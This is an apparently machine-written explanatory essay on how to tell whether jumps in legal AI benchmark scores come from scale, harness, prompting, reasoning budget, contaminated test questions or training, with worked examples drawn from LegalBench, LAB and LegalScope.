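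Harvey's experiment on due diligence better separates the effects of the harness and training. The agent must find risks in document collections of up to 80 million tokens. No model in an ordinary harness passed more than 43.8% of the criteria. GLM-5.2 passed 46.1% in a harness that let it search the documents with code and delegate reading to other agents. Further training inside that harness raised its score to 60.1%, a 14-point gain that came from training because the model and harness were otherwise the same. The size of the harness effect is less certain, because the 43.8% may be another model's score.

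To test a claim about scale, a developer should compare models straight after pretraining or give every size the same post-training. If a small model gains the ability after a few dozen steps of post-training, a larger model was not necessary for it.

### Prompts, worked examples and supplied law

A prompt can change a score by changing only the form of the answer. LegalBench's prompts were designed for older models that continue a text. For a prompt about how to classify a trade mark, the expected output is the single word "fanciful", the legal term for an invented name. A modern chat model may reply "the mark is fanciful" and be marked wrong because the scoring requires an exact match. Harvey avoided this in its own LegalBench runs by specifying the output format, without adding any legal content. If two models have the same legal knowledge but only the newer one answers in a single word,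 the score may jump from the older model to the newer.

Besides fixing the format, worked examples show the model what the task is and how to approach it, which is why they helped GPT-3 so much with addition. Researchers call this way of picking up a task from the prompt in-context learning.

Sheng Lu and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023) that in-context learning accounts for most supposed emergent abilities. They tested 18 models on 22 tasks, with and without worked examples. They also separated out the models with instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, because they suspected that it lets a model use in-context learning even when the prompt contains no examples. They found no good evidence that reasoning abilities emerged independently of in-context learning.

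If they are right, many of the jumps in the 2022 catalogue reflect one ability measured by different tests. The jumps would still be real, because larger models are better at learning from a prompt, and this improvement needs an explanation. A tester has to know whether a higher legal score reflects more knowledge of law or better use of examples, even if Havlík is right that the dispute over in-context learning misses what makes these abilities emergent.

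Later experiments with hinted scaling laws showed that the scale at which an ability appears depends on how much help the prompt provides. A tester can measure this by giving every model the same questions with zero, one and five worked examples. If the jump appears only with examples, the larger models have become better at using the examples.

Supplying the relevant law changes the task. Without the law or a search tool, a model must remember the rule and apply it. With a search tool, the model must find the rule and apply it. With the right provision in the prompt, it only has to apply the rule. The invented scores below show why a tester should run all three conditions.

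| Accuracy on statutory questions | From memory | With its own search | With the right provision supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Newer model | 55% | 68% | 72% |

With search, the newer model scores 23 points higher than the older one. When both are given the provision, it scores only 2 points higher, so it has improved at remembering and finding law but hardly at applying it. A developer who tested the older model from memory and the newer one with search would have reported a jump of 38 points. The tax study by Nay and colleagues and Legal Research Bench both varied the models' access to the law.

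Training a model on files can also partly replace searching them. Harvey and the company Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B on a fictional law firm's files before testing it on questions about them. Its criterion pass rate improved by more than 15%, and completed runs used 58% fewer tokens. A model trained on a firm's files might seem to have gained legal skill when it has gained knowledge of that firm.

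### Reasoning effort

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much of it they write. For an ordinary network, the computation for one answer is roughly

compute per answer ≈ 2 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters and T the number of tokens the model processes. A model can therefore spend ten times as much computation on an answer without having a single extra parameter.

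Letting a newer model reason for longer can exaggerate a jump in scores. In an invented example, an older model scores 20% with 10,000 tokens per task, 30% with 100,000 and 40% with a million, and the newer model scores 8 points more at every level. If the developer's default was 10,000 tokens for the older model and is a million for the newer one, the published scores rise from 20% to 48%, and 20 of those 28 points come from the longer reasoning. Evaluators can check for this by running both models at several token budgets and comparing their scores at each one.

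The effect of reasoning effort also depends on the task. *LEGALSCOPE* (Han, Zhao et al., 2026) tested models on law exam questions and arguments about real court cases. GPT-5.5 scored 8.3 points higher on the exams at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, but only 1.8 points higher on the cases. On a small sample of cases marked by lawyers, the medium setting did slightly better than the high one. Testing only on exams would have overestimated the benefit for casework.

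More tokens do not guarantee a better result in agent tests either. In Vals AI's October results, Kimi K3.1 Pro used 32 million tokens per LAB task and completed 11.7% of tasks, while Kimi K3 used 7.5 million and completed 12.9%. The token totals probably include documents the agent read repeatedly, so they only roughly indicate how much each model reasoned.

### Test questions in the training data

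If a model's training data included a test question and its answer, the model can score well by reproducing the memorised answer. Larger models tend to memorise more, so memorisation can look like an improvement in ability due to scale. A newer model may also have been trained on text from after the test's publication, while an older model was not.

Comparing a model's scores on old and new questions can reveal that it saw the old ones in training, but the new ones may simply be harder. An earlier model whose training ended before either set appeared can serve as a control, since a gap in its scores would suggest that the two sets differ in difficulty.

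| | Questions published in 2024 | Questions written in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model (training text up to 2023) | 61% | 58% |
| Later model (training text up to mid-2026) | 84% | 70% |

The earlier model drops by 3 points on the new questions, which suggests they are slightly harder. The later model drops by 14, so about 11 points of its score on the old questions may come from having seen them. That would reduce its improvement from 23 points to 12. With 200 questions in each set, the standard error of the 11-point estimate is about 6 points, which is too large for a firm conclusion. With 500 questions in each set, it would be about 4 points.

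A second check is to rewrite the questions. Changing names, amounts and wording should barely affect a model that can apply the law. The tester should also change a fact so that the correct answer reverses. In the invented lease question, the sale of the company's shares did not need the landlord's consent, but it would if the lease defined "assignment" to include a change of control. A model that still gives the original answer may be recalling the old question, or it may have missed the new definition. Repeating the test with a similar question that was never published helps to distinguish the two.

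New, private questions are the safest option. Han and colleagues warn that their public exam questions may be in the models' training text, so they treat the scores as useful for comparing models but not as a clean test of how well models handle new questions. They recommend adding questions collected after a model's training has ended. Mercor went further when it tested Tenet on 100 private legal tasks. It ran the model itself and did not show Harvey the tasks or the score on each.

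Keeping the test questions private is not enough if the training set contains similar ones. The Stanford students therefore put each group of related tasks entirely in either the training set or the test set. LAB's private set protects against memorised answers, but a developer can still train on the public tasks and their marking sheets. A model may then learn what Harvey's markers look for, in which case its score will rise faster than its usefulness on a law firm's own files.

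### From exams to real cases

A jump on a narrow test may not reflect a broader ability. LegalScope was designed to examine whether it does in law. Han and colleagues collected 861 exam questions from the United States, China, the United Kingdom and Australia, and built 276 prompts from 56 anonymised Chinese judgments. For each legal issue in a judgment, the model has to support the court's approach in response to one prompt and argue against it in response to another. It gets the facts but has to choose the legal authorities itself. An AI judge scores whether the authorities are relevant, whether the answer respects the facts and instructions, and whether the argument is sound.

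Across 28 models and settings, exam and case scores had a correlation of 0.817, but this depends heavily on the weakest models. Among the 16 that scored above 70 on the exams, the published scores give a correlation of only about 0.37. A correlation normally falls when the range of scores is narrower, and with 16 models it is very imprecise. Still, exam scores are a much weaker guide to which of two strong models is better at casework than the overall correlation suggests.

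Some pairs of models show how far the two kinds of score can diverge.

| Comparison | Change on exams | Change on cases |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 over Grok 4.3 | 0.0 | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) over GPT-5.4 Mini | +2.4 | +9.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 over DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.7 | −1.5 |

Grok showed clear improvement in case score but none in exam score, while DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite. Fluent answers often failed on cases because they relied on an overly broad rule or added facts that weren't in the case. In one dispute over whether a court should have ordered a new expert appraisal, models that supported the court's refusal invented details of the original appraisal.

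The case scores are less reliable than the exam scores, however. The AI judge's marks for individual exam answers had a correlation of 0.91 with those of human reviewers, but on cases its correlation with the marks of two practising lawyers was 0.31. The judge was based on GPT-5.5 and gave GPT-5.5 at the high setting 92.8 on cases, while the lawyers gave it 77.9. The lawyers ranked Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting well above GPT-5.5 at the high setting, while the judge ranked it lower. The lawyers marked only 10 of the 276 prompts, so their ranking is also uncertain.

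Most of the exam questions are American and all the cases are Chinese, which could also weaken the correlation between exam and case scores. This is probably not the main reason, since scores on the Chinese exam questions alone had a similar correlation with the case scores (0.788).

A narrow test can also miss a jump. In Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026), the top three models score within 0.3 points of each other. A model could become able to handle large case files without scoring higher on this test. Anyone who claims that legal reasoning has emerged should therefore look for a rise at about the same scale on several kinds of legal work that require the same reasoning in different formats.

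### Changing one factor at a time

The basic design starts with the older model in its original set-up and changes one factor in each run. But the order of the changes can affect how much of the gain is attributed to each factor, as the Stanford results show. Going from Qwen3.5-9B in the plain harness to GPT-5.5 in the legal harness raises the criterion pass rate by 35 points. Changing the model first adds 45 points, and then changing the harness subtracts 10. Changing the harness first adds 29 points, and then changing the model adds only 6.

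When the model and the harness both change, neither order of swapping them gives the one correct split of the jump, because the effect of each depends on the other. A tester should run all four combinations of old and new model and harness, and report the model's effect in each harness. With five factors at two levels each, running every combination would take 32 runs. A tester can instead start with 12, by running the complete old and new set-ups and then swapping each factor alone in each set-up. Further combinations are needed only where a factor's effect differs between the two set-ups.

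On Vals AI's version of LAB, for example, the all-pass rate rose from 7.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 16.3% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The 9.2-point rise is about 2.2 times its standard error if the results are independent. That is statistically significant for a comparison chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence if someone picked this pair because the rise was large.

Several other causes of the jump are unlikely. The same judges graded both models on the same 120 private tasks, and Vals AI disables internet access. Other models' scores stayed the same between the October and November rankings, so the grading apparently did not change. Artificial Analysis also found a rise, using a different harness and different judges.

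GPT-6 Astra's low starting score still needs an explanation. In Vals AI's October results, it completed fewer tasks than MiMo V2.6 Flash, which completed 13.3%. GPT-6 Astra cost $25.46 per task, while MiMo V2.6 Flash cost $0.09. GPT-6 Astra may have been unusually badly suited to the harness or the marking sheets, and its successor may have improved mainly by fitting them better.

| Remaining cause | Run that would test it |
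|---|---|
| Fit with the harness | Both models in the current harness and in one tuned for GPT-6 Astra |
| Reasoning effort | Both models at several equal token budgets |
| Training on LAB's public tasks | Both models on new assignments with a different style of marking sheet |
| Other post-training | Both pretrained models after identical post-training |
| Scale | Pretrained models of several sizes, with the same training text and post-training |

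Outsiders can do the first three, but only OpenAI can do the last two. OpenAI could settle part of the question more easily by saying whether both products started from the same pretrained model. If they did, pretraining scale cannot have caused the jump.
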